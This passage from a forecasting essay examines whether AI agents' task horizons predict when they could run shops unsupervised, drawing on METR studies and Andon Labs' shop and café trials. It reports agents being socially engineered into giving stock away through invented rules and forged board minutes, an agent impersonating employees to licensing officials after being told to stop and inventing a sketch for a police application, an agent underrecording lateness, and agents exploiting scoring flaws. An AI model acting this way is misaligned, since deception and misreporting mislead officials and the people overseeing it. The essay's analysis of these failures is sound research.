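| 20 months (Tesla's rate) | 76 | 142 | 209 |

If the task horizon for software work doubles every four months, it reaches one work month after 15 months. A domain whose horizon starts at a tenth of software's would reach that level 13 months after software if it doubled at the same pace. If it doubled every seven months, it would get there 35 months after software, because the gap would keep growing, from tenfold at the start to eightyfold after 28 months. A domain that started equally far behind but doubled every three months would catch up with software in 40 months.

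### Whether one growth rate fits all work

On the hopeful reading of this evidence, all domains follow the same growth curve but some started later, so a forecaster needs one growth rate and an offset for each kind of work. METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, but it found similar exponential trends in the domains it examined. AISI's doubling time before Mythos was within weeks of METR's. Scores on the original OSWorld rose about as fast as one would have predicted from the 2025 comparison.

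The choice of domains may have biased the comparison towards this conclusion. METR notes that researchers may tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. Benchmark tasks also take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. METR had good enough data on only one domain with very short horizons, computer use, so it could not tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. It also points out that its benchmarks hardly test the skills needed for management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

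Alternatively, horizon levels may vary so much, even within one job, that a single number is misleading. The Remote Labor Index supports this most directly, since task length did not predict success there at all. Price can also fail to predict success. METR found that OpenAI's o1 did no worse on expensive freelance programming jobs than on cheap ones, although the work resembled tasks in METR's suite. The leading model also depends on the kind of work. In Snorkel AI's rankings, Grok 4.6 comes first in finance, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads or ties for first on several programming benchmarks.

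The evidence favours a shared growth rate in task horizons for computer work that a program can check, and forecasts for that work can be corrected with an offset of 10 to 100. The evidence is much weaker for design, negotiation and judgment. Some of that work may have no horizon to extrapolate, in which case no offset can correct the forecast. Even within one field, real work may be harder than the benchmarks because it is messier.

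### The weakest link in a shop

Whether a domain delays an AI-run shop depends on how its horizon compares with the length of the tasks the shop needs, so the domain with the shortest horizon may not be the one that causes the delay. In the kitchenware shop, placing an order took at most an hour, while pricing needed continuing attention that totalled 36 hours over three months.

Suppose that in February 2026 the computer-use horizon was a hundredth of the software horizon, the pricing horizon was a tenth of it, and both doubled every four months. Computer use would reach a one-hour horizon after 12 months, and pricing would reach 36 hours after 20 months. The agent would then have an even chance of placing an order through a clumsy supplier website about eight months before it had an even chance of managing prices for a season.

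An agent running a shop can also buy help with some of the work it does badly. If it cannot produce a good advertisement, it can pay a freelancer $200 for one, as human shopkeepers do, and still be running the business unsupervised. The same is true if it pays an accountant to file the accounts, as long as the accountant does not correct its decisions.

Pricing, choosing stock and dealing with suppliers are the hardest to hand over, because whoever does them is managing the shop. These benchmarks also cover them least. The Remote Labor Index excluded projects that required direct contact with clients or a long wait to see whether the work had succeeded, and a price change involves such a wait. Without a measurement of how far agents' horizon on pricing lags their horizon on software, a forecaster has to guess the gap. With horizons doubling every four months, agents would have reached a 36-hour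 horizon on pricing in August 2026 if pricing is no harder for them than software, or would reach it in late 2028 if their horizon on pricing is 100 times shorter.

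## What happens when tasks are messy and people judge the result

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program scores the result. A shopkeeper has to work out what needs doing while conditions change, and other people judge the result. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) adds that goals can shift during a project and that people may disagree about the result even after it ends. If these features only shorten the task horizon by a fixed factor, they delay an AI-run business as a domain offset does. If they also slow the horizon's growth, the delay could be much longer. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (80,000 Hours) lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI.

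### How METR scored messiness

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that they expected to make real work harder for agents than test tasks. Two contractors and a researcher labelled the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for each feature, and a task's messiness score is the number of features it has. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

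Under the same definitions, the kitchenware shop would score between 12 and 15.

| Feature | Example in the shop | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Real work, not simplified | The whole business | Yes |
| Limited resource | Opening cash | Yes |
| Hard to reset | Emails already sent, pans already sold | Yes |
| Irreversible mistakes likely | A weak manager orders far too much for Christmas | Yes |
| Changing environment | Rivals change prices while the agent does nothing | Yes |
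| Unclear causes | Sales rise after a discount in a rainy week | Yes |
| Scoring not fully automatic | A program can read the bank balance but not judge the management | Depends on the standard |
| Unstated purpose | Selling everything at a loss would meet a sales target | Yes |
| Unclear scoring | How much profit to give up for goodwill | Yes |
| Others exploit weak play | A supplier overcharges a careless buyer | Yes |
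| No ready way to check answers | Nobody can confirm the spring order in January | Yes |
| Real-time coordination | A delivery arrives while customers wait | Yes |
| Changing its own tools | Writing a program to track promises | Optional |
| Improving its own general ability | None needed | No |
| Seeking information | Asking why a delivery is late | Yes |
| Novel situation | A flooded stockroom | Sometimes |

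METR's tasks lack most of these features. A program can score every task, and none involves dealing with another autonomous agent, although five require the agent to write code that withstands an adversary. Few tasks involve a scarce resource, and in most tasks nothing changes unless the agent acts.

Among HCAST tasks of equal length, each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not explain. On METR's typical curve, a drop of 8 percentage points near a 50% success rate corresponds to about half a doubling of task length. The shop scores 12 for messiness, about 9 points above METR's average task, so its horizon would be nearly five doublings shorter, or about a twenty-seventh as long. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of 19 months.

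This estimate extends the relationship well beyond METR's data. It is probably too high, because Kwa and colleagues chose features they expected to be hard for the models of the time. They warn that adjustments based on these features may work less well for much later models. Adding the full 19 months to a domain offset measured on messy tasks would also count some of the same difficulty twice.

A change that makes a task messier for people can help an agent. In one HCAST task, the agent has to search a collection of documents to answer a question that includes the phrase "According to the AR report". Kwa and colleagues replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched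 for the exact words "AR report", missed the file because its title was "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely.

Progress was about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the less messy and the messier groups. Kwa and colleagues found no plateau specific to the messier group. But even the messiest tasks in that group scored only 8 for messiness, and few short tasks were very messy, so these results are limited evidence about a shop that scores at least 12.

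Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph* and argues that METR's tasks are so contrived that we can learn almost nothing from the measurements about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Progress was similar on the messier and less messy tasks, which is some evidence against this. If progress had slowed as soon as tasks became slightly messier, the growth rate would be a poor guide to real work.

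### Automatic tests compared with human judgement

Programs graded every task in METR's suite, so messiness scores cannot show how much agents benefit from automatic grading. To measure this, METR had people review work that automatic tests had also graded.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real programming tasks from two large open-source projects. Maintainers, the people who look after the code, had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent did not see the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions. It passed all of a task's tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

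METR then reviewed the agent's work on 15 of the jobs and judged none of it usable as delivered. Each submission had at least three of five kinds of fault, such as missing documentation or inadequate tests written by the agent. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make a submission usable. For the four submissions that had passed the maintainers' tests, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole job.

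The jobs were not unusually hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's suite, so a 38% success rate on jobs averaging 1.3 hours is roughly what one would expect. The much lower score came from the stricter standard. The sample was small, and David Rein of METR advised readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously. The reviewers had not written the original solutions, and both projects had unusually high standards for documentation and testing.

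A larger study from METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects in which automatic tests check whether a proposed fix works. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models to 95 of the problems. METR did not tell them which fixes came from AI and asked them to ignore missing tests, since the agents had not been told to write any. METR counted fixes that failed the automatic tests as rejected.

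The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, scores from maintainers averaged 24 percentage points lower than scores from the automatic tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests. Some rejected fixes had poor style, while others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem. The gap was similar when METR also counted fixes that were more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

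METR converted both sets of results into 50% horizons.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about six times longer when automatic tests judged the work than when maintainers did. If horizons double every four months, closing that gap would take ten or eleven months. The growth rates are much less certain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out about 15 months before Sonnet 4.5, and over that period the horizon doubled roughly every four months by the automatic tests and every seven and a half months by the maintainers' decisions. But these estimates are noisy: under maintainer review, GPT-5 had the same two-minute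 horizon as the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to METR, the doubling time under maintainer review could be anywhere from two months shorter to 158 months longer than under the automatic tests.

The success rates give only slightly stronger evidence. Maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold. When METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.

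The sixfold gap does not transfer directly to a shop. Shoppers won't mind if the agent's files are untidy, though a missing note about a supplier's terms could cause trouble months later. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems with style and project standards. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected fix. But nobody sends work back in an unsupervised shop, so the agent has to notice for itself when its work is not good enough.

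### The flat horizon on OpenAI's research tasks

The newest models in METR's study of maintainers were from September 2025. Newer evidence on messy work comes from OpenAI's figures on how often its agents complete real research tasks without human help. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), Naam concluded from these figures that the 80% horizon stayed at roughly 15 minutes from January to July. Even on tasks under 15 minutes, agents succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time. Using the rule that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to have an 80% horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long.

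After OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method in November, Naam put OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes and Google's at about nine. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. By his calculation, extending METR's trend with the ECI gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

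OpenAI's published success rates support Naam's reading of the 80% horizon, which hardly grew from March to October on the curve fitted earlier to those rates. But that reading leaves out the 50% horizon, which more than doubled on the same curve, so agents did get better at longer tasks.

Some of the gap between OpenAI's tasks and METR's could come from how each measures human time. METR's contractors, who were new to the code, took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a few issues. If OpenAI's estimates are based on its own researchers, 16 minutes of their work might take an outsider between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. That range includes METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, which Naam gives as three hours. Naam accepts that this effect could explain a tenfold gap, but thinks the actual gap is too large. A fixed difference in measurement also cannot explain why the horizon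 stopped growing.

A constant share of impossible tasks can't explain it either. Suppose one task in ten is impossible because the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to complete 89% of the possible ones. On METR's typical curve, this cuts the 80% horizon by more than half, but that horizon still doubles whenever the agent's horizon on the possible tasks doubles.

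The horizon therefore stayed flat either because agents became little more reliable at short tasks or because researchers gave better agents harder jobs, as OpenAI warned they might. A researcher who once asked an agent to rename a variable might now ask why a training run went wrong, even if both jobs would take an expert ten minutes. OpenAI's published totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

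Data from Anthropic also suggest that agents still need people. According to Naam, the company's chart shows its models collaborating on or leading more than 90% of its AI research tasks but completing none autonomously. If a person corrects an agent once during a task it leads, that task would not meet the definition of unsupervised operation.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* contrasts Naam's view with METR's report that AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, and with an argument by Dwarkesh Patel. Patel points out that AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving a famous open problem in mathematics within a few years. He expects similar progress in AI research, because both fields reward persistent work on many relatively easy ideas. If he is right, slow progress on routine research tasks may be a poor guide to what comes next. Persistence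 would help less in running a shop, because an agent can test a hundred mathematical ideas in a day but may need weeks to see the effect of one new price.

### A fixed delay or slower growth

As with domain offsets, slower growth delays the forecast much more than a fixed reduction in the horizon. If Claude Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon fell to two hours when people judged the work, and then doubled every four months, it would reach one work month in about 26 months, compared with 15 months from the full twelve hours. If the two-hour horizon doubled every seven months instead, it would take about 45 months. If the 80% horizon stayed flat, as it almost did on OpenAI's tasks, the trend could not be used to forecast a date for work that requires that reliability.

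The main evidence for a fixed delay is that both of METR's messiness groups improved by 40 points. The maintainers' reviews also show agents improving at things the automatic tests do not score. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agents improved mainly in code quality. METR saw agents make partial progress on documentation and other hard-to-score goals, and suggested that these skills might lag behind the others but improve just as fast.

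The case for slower growth rests on how companies train agents. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with much of a shop's pricing and choice of stock. If most new training improves only what programs can score, the gap between test results and useful work will widen. METR warns that optimizing for such scores may also encourage agents to exploit flaws in the scoring.

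AI judges might remove this obstacle. METR argues that the gap is less likely to be a fundamental barrier if language models can give useful rewards for messy or subjective tasks. But an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index accepted three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human reviewers did. Training against such a judge could teach an agent to produce work that only looks finished. A year of sales data would be a better test of how well an agent runs a shop, but it would arrive too slowly to provide many training examples.

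There is strong evidence that messiness lowers the horizon, but weaker evidence that it slows the horizon's growth. The maintainers' reviews and OpenAI's 80% horizon both suggest slower growth, but noise could explain the result from the reviews, and a changing mix of tasks could explain OpenAI's. The finding of equal growth is also limited because it covers fairly tidy tasks and ends in May 2025, before much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning could have had an effect. A forecast for messy work should therefore treat a seven-month doubling time as a serious possibility, even if software horizons keep doubling every four months.

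Repeating the maintainers' review with newer models would be the most direct way to tell the two apart. The first study covered models released over about 15 months. Spreading the same number of models over 30 months would roughly halve the statistical error in the difference between growth rates, enough to detect a real difference of 9.6 points a year. The new study would need harder problems, because once models pass nearly all the automatic tests, those scores can hardly rise, and the gap would shrink even if human reviewers still rejected much of the work.

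OpenAI could resolve part of the dispute over its data by saving a set of tasks from early 2026 and giving it to each new model. If the 80% horizon rose on these tasks but stayed flat on researchers' current requests, harder requests would explain the difference. If it stayed flat on both, agents would have made little progress in reliability.

Neither test would cover work as messy as running a shop. Testing that would require tasks of several lengths with messiness scores of 9 or more, measurements of how long people take to do them, and people to judge the results. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues is a step towards this because it includes open-ended tasks that people score. One round of results can show that judgement lags behind coding, but METR would have to give the same tasks to later models to find out whether the gap is growing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist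 quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

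## Customers, staff, adversaries and physical goods in AI-run shops

Since 2025, AI agents have run a few real shops, vending machines and a café while researchers watched. Running these businesses involves work that METR's software tasks leave out, such as refusing an employee's request for a day off. If agents also get better at this work as their software horizons lengthen, the trend can still help forecast when they could run a business unsupervised. Otherwise, an agent with a one-year programming horizon could still fail at running a shop, for example by giving away its stock.

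| Demand | METR's software tasks | A shop |
|---|---|---|
| Social | The agent works alone | Hiring, rotas, refusing requests, discipline |
| Adversarial | Five tasks require code that withstands an adversary, but no opponent talks to the agent | Customers and suppliers who keep trying until a trick works |
| Physical | Everything happens on a computer | Stock, premises, permits and people to do the lifting |

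### The trials

The start-up Andon Labs set up all of these businesses. In the earliest, a trial Anthropic named Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

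Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius got a database of customers and suppliers, could always see what each item had cost, and reported to another agent, a chief executive called Seymour Cash. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. In mid-November, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try to break a machine in their newsroom.

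In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles, games and prints. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. An agent called Mona has run the Andon Café in Stockholm since mid-April. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent in each business directs others that handle purchasing, messages and deliveries.

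| Trial | Period | Model | Human help | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Restocking | Lost money |
| Project Vend, phase two | Later in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Restocking, approving purchases, undoing customers' tricks | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Andon Market | Since April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, later Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Shop staff, help with permits, prompts from researchers | $61,186 left of $100,000 in August |
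| Andon Café | Since April 2026 | Google's Gemini | Baristas, researchers ready to step in | Over $5,700 in sales, under $5,000 of the budget left in May |

Andon Market's balance fell by $38,814 in five months, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Rent for those months was $37,500, at $7,500 a month. If the account pays the rent, Luna, the agent running the shop, would have had slightly more cash left if it had signed the lease and never opened. The fall in cash overstates the shop's losses, because some of the money bought fittings and stock that the shop still has. But it leaves out wages if Andon Labs, which formally employs the staff, pays them from another account. At the same rate of loss, the remaining money would run out in spring 2027. The café was also struggling to make a profit, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*.

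None of the later trials was unsupervised. Anthropic writes that in phase two the agents still needed a lot of human support, for physical work and for resolving difficult situations with customers. At Andon Market, a monitoring program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs' staff, who can intervene through Slack.

### Hiring, leave and discipline

Luna handled most of the hiring alone. It advertised on the job site Indeed, held about 20 interviews of five to 15 minutes each, and turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. The founders had expected some of the rejected applicants to fit well, but told Good Morning America that they did not step in. Luna also made mistakes that a human manager would probably have avoided. It tried to hire someone in Afghanistan, according to OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils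 Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), and failed to schedule any staff for opening day, according to SFist (2026).

Both agents were bad at refusing requests. Luna and Mona received 26 requests for leave between them and approved every one, according to 虎嗅网's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026). One employee asked Luna for the next day off to attend a friend's graduation. No colleague could cover the shift and the employee was ready to come in after all, but Luna insisted on granting the leave, and the shop stayed shut that day. Another employee wanted to work every day in May to save for a car. Luna agreed after a few questions, although local law forbids working seven days in a row, and Andon Labs had to step in. Mona offered one barista more pay than the barista had asked for.

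Luna's most widely reported decision was to dismiss an employee for lateness. It had written a staff handbook six days before hiring them. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further late arrivals could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday. Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, and repeatedly told the employee not to worry.

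Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, because it had no earlier formal step on file. A manager at Andon Labs then told Luna that formal conversations had already taken place in person, and asked it to consider whether the shop was the right place for this employee. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, admitted that this was a leading question, according to Профиль's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Some press reports say Luna gave the employee months of warnings and extra training, but its message about the missing formal step suggests otherwise.

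The handbook's warning rule counted only unexcused lateness, and Luna excused the employee each time. Without those excuses, the rule should have triggered a warning within days of the first late arrival, because someone who is late for three shifts in four will, on average, be late for the third time on the fourth shift. A program that counted late arrivals in Luna's own records would have helped little, because Luna had left out most of them. The program would have had to read the clock-in times directly.

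Longer software horizons should make an agent less likely to forget its handbook, because a programming project that takes a person weeks also requires the agent to remember early decisions and apply them later. Longer horizons have less bearing on leniency, because software tasks rarely require an agent to disappoint anyone.

Luna could be strict. When the employee wrote that they were leaving the shop during a shift, Luna told them to turn around at once, checked the front-door camera and recorded a significant performance issue. Leaving the shop empty was a single event that broke an obvious rule, whereas the lateness built up over many polite messages, each easy to excuse, so someone had to notice the pattern without being asked.

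Newer models have not clearly done better. Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 when it dismissed the employee, according to Andon Labs. In July, after Luna switched to the more capable Fable 5, an employee announced a half-hour delay but opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded no issue, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal with seven leading models and reported that most would have made the same decision. But it published no evidence that any of them would have looked for the handbook on their own, which is the harder part of the job.

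Anthropic suspects much of the leniency comes from training models to be helpful, which leads them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, companies could remove it by training models differently, without any change in the software horizon. Petersson says models are already learning to pursue goals more ruthlessly, and worries about what that would mean for the people they manage. When agents can refuse a request therefore depends more on what AI companies choose to reward than on the doubling time.

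Leniency towards staff probably explains little of the shop's loss, although Andon Labs partly blames it for the falling balance. A day with the door locked wastes about $250 in rent, plus whatever the shop would have earned. Luna described the hour after opening as always quiet, so late starts probably lost few sales. Approving a month of illegal shifts could have done much more damage, because a labour inspector could have penalised the shop.

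### Customers and suppliers who cheat

Anthropic's employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. In phase one, they got it to issue discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted and give away items, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% employee discount when Anthropic employees made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end the discounts, but offered them again within days.

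In phase two, the shop's chief executive, Seymour Cash, had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour granted requests for leniency about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite Seymour's involvement.

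Wall Street Journal reporters twice got Claudius to give its goods away. One told Claudius that it was breaking a newspaper rule he had invented and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius set every price to zero (FlowingData, 2025). Another reporter produced a document describing the business as a company devoted to fun, along with minutes of a fictitious board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's powers of approval and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted it, and everything was free again, according to To Vima. The loss was hundreds of dollars according to the Journal's headline, preserved in the AI Incident Database, and over $1,000 according to Toohey (2025) in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*.

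These tricks violate the assumption of a fixed hazard rate, because a customer who wants free food remembers what failed yesterday, tries something else today, and repeats whatever works. A fixed rate may fairly describe random slips, such as misreading a delivery date.

Suppose an agent resists 99% of all tricks. If ordinary customers try one new trick a week, the chance that one succeeds within 90 days is 12%. A determined customer who tries 20 a day has an even chance of success within 69 attempts, or about three and a half days. Once a trick succeeds, the customer can reuse it and tell friends about it. Because the same trick works almost every time, the unchanged agent's chance of failing per attempt rises from 1% to nearly 100%.

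If the agent resisted 99.9% of tricks instead, the determined customer would need about five weeks to have a 50% chance of tricking it. But anyone with access to the same model could test tricks on it at home and bring one that works to the shop. If a chain ran all its shops on that model, they would all have the same weakness at once.

An average success rate is therefore the wrong measure when an opponent chooses the task. An agent can improve on nearly all of METR's tasks and still have a single weakness that a thief can exploit. The rate of attack also depends on who uses the machine. Anthropic admits that phase two went better partly because its employees had grown tired of pressing for deals, whereas the Journal's newsroom staff were new to the machine.

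Longer software horizons might help indirectly. An agent better at long investigations could look up the company's registration, find the real directors and ask them whether the meeting took place. But it would first have to suspect the document, and programmers seldom have reason to suspect the person who assigned the task.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have given in because its context window filled with instructions and conversations. Larger windows and better memory would reduce that problem, as they would for software agents. But Claudius had also accepted the invented rule, without any forged minutes to support it.

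Training clearly affects which requests an agent refuses. Even in phase one, Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. AI companies train models hard to refuse such requests, but nobody had trained Claudius to defend a profit margin. Later models may have improved. Petersson told Fortune in June 2026 that the vending machine at Anthropic had become slightly boring after six months, and that after a year he did not think humans could do much better. He did not describe a test with human managers or new attackers.

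The set-up was at least as important at the Journal. Anthropic had added no special defences against manipulation in either phase. A till that refused any price below cost would have kept prices up whatever the board minutes contained. The owner would lose some flexibility, because a good manager sometimes has to sell old stock at a loss.

Seymour, by contrast, was a poor safeguard because it ran on the same model as Claudius. If two managers each fall for one trick in ten, both will fall for only one in 100 if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if the second falls for everything that fools the first.

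Dishonest suppliers are harder to guard against, since a shop has to believe some of what they say. A wholesaler who blames a price rise on a late frost, for example, may be telling the truth. Project Vend was a weak test of this, because Andon Labs played the wholesaler in phase one and a human checked every purchase in phase two. Luna has a company card and can lose money faster. A customer's trick usually costs the shop a shelf of snacks, but a fake supplier could end the business with one email by taking a $20,000 deposit for Christmas stock. Such a loss is a fatal error in the repair model, and adversaries deliberately look for ways to cause one.

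### Stock, premises and permits

Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they could not cook the eggs, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. According to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the baristas put these purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the Hall of Shame. The title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that Luna made a similar mistake.

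Most of these mistakes would be easy to prevent. Anyone who visits the café can see that it has no stove, but Mona needed an equipment list or photographs. A limit on unusual orders would have caught the tomatoes. Ability also played some part, because a careful agent would have asked what was in the kitchen before buying eggs. Agents with longer task horizons might check more often, since programmers also have to find out what a system contains before they change it.

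Mona's dealings with the authorities went worse. It applied to the police for outdoor seating with a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*. It also wrote to the alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a person sooner. After being told to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

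Filling in a permit application is similar to a software task because the agent reads instructions and produces a document. Better agents will probably make fewer formal mistakes, and the café did pass a Swedish labour inspection. But inventing the sketch and borrowing names were dishonest, and an agent can do both more skilfully as it improves. The applications waste officials' time, which does not affect the café's accounts until an official refuses a licence.

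AI-run shops still need people to carry, cook and clean. In Butter-Bench, a test Andon Labs published in 2025, language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner to run errands such as delivering butter. People scored 95% and the best model scored 40%. The result predates every model Luna has used, and it matters mainly for shops without human staff.

It is hard, though, to hire people for physical work without also getting their judgment. The baristas who warned Mona about the exploding eggs were correcting its decision, which the strict standard for an unsupervised shop forbids. An owner would not want them to stay silent, so a trial could record each objection and how much the mistake would probably have cost. Researchers could then estimate how the café would have done without the advice.

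Staff can also leave. One barista told AFP that Mona sends messages at all hours of the night, forgets his holiday requests and regularly asks him to pay for purchases himself (Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*). If a café's barista resigns, the café closes until the agent finds another, however good the agent is at bookkeeping. Petersson expects AI to create much economic value but to run short of physical labour. That would make keeping staff one of an agent's most valuable skills, and a longer time horizon on programming tasks is weak evidence that an agent has it.

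### How much staff, tools and rules can cover

Those who expect AI-run shops soon can reply that every human shopkeeper has support too. A till adds up the bill, an accountant files the tax return, and the manager uses a checklist to remember to lock the back door. An agent's shop with similar help would still count as unsupervised.

Project Vend is the best evidence for this view. In phase one, Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. In phase two, it reliably found products, set profitable prices and completed sales with honest customers. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that made Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Tools that showed each item's cost and collected payment before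 ordering also removed some common ways of losing money.

Good rules can make the forecast date for unsupervised shops much earlier. If fatal errors occur at a steady rate, a rule that prevents half of them lets a shop run twice as long with the same chance of survival. If each doubling of the task horizon also halves the rate of fatal errors, the rule has the same effect as one doubling, or about four months of progress.

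It is unclear how much of the improvement in phase two came from rules, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months in which its employees lost interest in asking for discounts. Running the old model with the new tools, against equally determined customers, would separate these effects.

The rules also came from people who had watched the agent fail, and an owner who leaves an agent alone for three months won't be there to add new ones. Anthropic updated Claudius's instructions with lessons from phase one, but new problems still appeared. Claudius and Seymour agreed to a forward contract for onions before another employee told them that a 1958 US law prohibits it. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

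The agent could write its own rules, as Luna did with its handbook, but that rule failed because Luna had to remember it. A limit built into the till or the payroll program doesn't depend on the agent's memory. Such limits suit prices, working hours and order sizes, which a program can check. They are less useful for judgments, such as whether a late supplier's apology is sincere.

### Few shops and many helpers

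Andon Labs set up all of these trials, so they share its tools, its staff and its way of writing instructions. The company aims to build autonomous organizations without humans in the loop, according to Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, so a successful shop would advertise its business. Comic failures also attract attention, and the company describes the café as a place to find out how agents fail. The company therefore has reason to publicize striking successes and failures over uneventful weeks. Anthropic also had an interest in the results, since it was testing its own models.

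The attention also brought the café between 50 and 80 curious visitors a day in its early weeks, many of whom would have had no reason to visit an ordinary café. Sales may fall as the novelty wears off. Andon Market's founders said at the start that they did not expect it to be lucrative, so its losses are weak evidence of bad management unless they can be compared with the results of a human-run shop on the same street paying the same rent.

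The dismissal is a single event, although The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) calls it an apparent milestone in AI's move from workplace tool to boss. Reports disagree on which model was involved. Stan names Sonnet 4.6, while Andon Labs names Opus 4.8 in its own post. With one or two shops per model, nobody can work out a failure rate or tell whether it halves as task horizons double.

The most useful thing Andon Labs could publish is a complete log of the times its staff stepped in, with a judgement of what would have happened if they hadn't. Suppose staff stepped in once every two weeks. The shop would look the same from outside whether one intervention in ten or every intervention prevented a fatal error, but the agent's chance of lasting 90 days alone would be 53% in the first case and about 0.2% in the second.

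## Testing the extrapolation on simulated businesses

Real AI-run shops can't show how long an agent would last alone, because there are too few of them and their owners step in too often. In a simulation, researchers can run the same period of trading many times without helping the agent.

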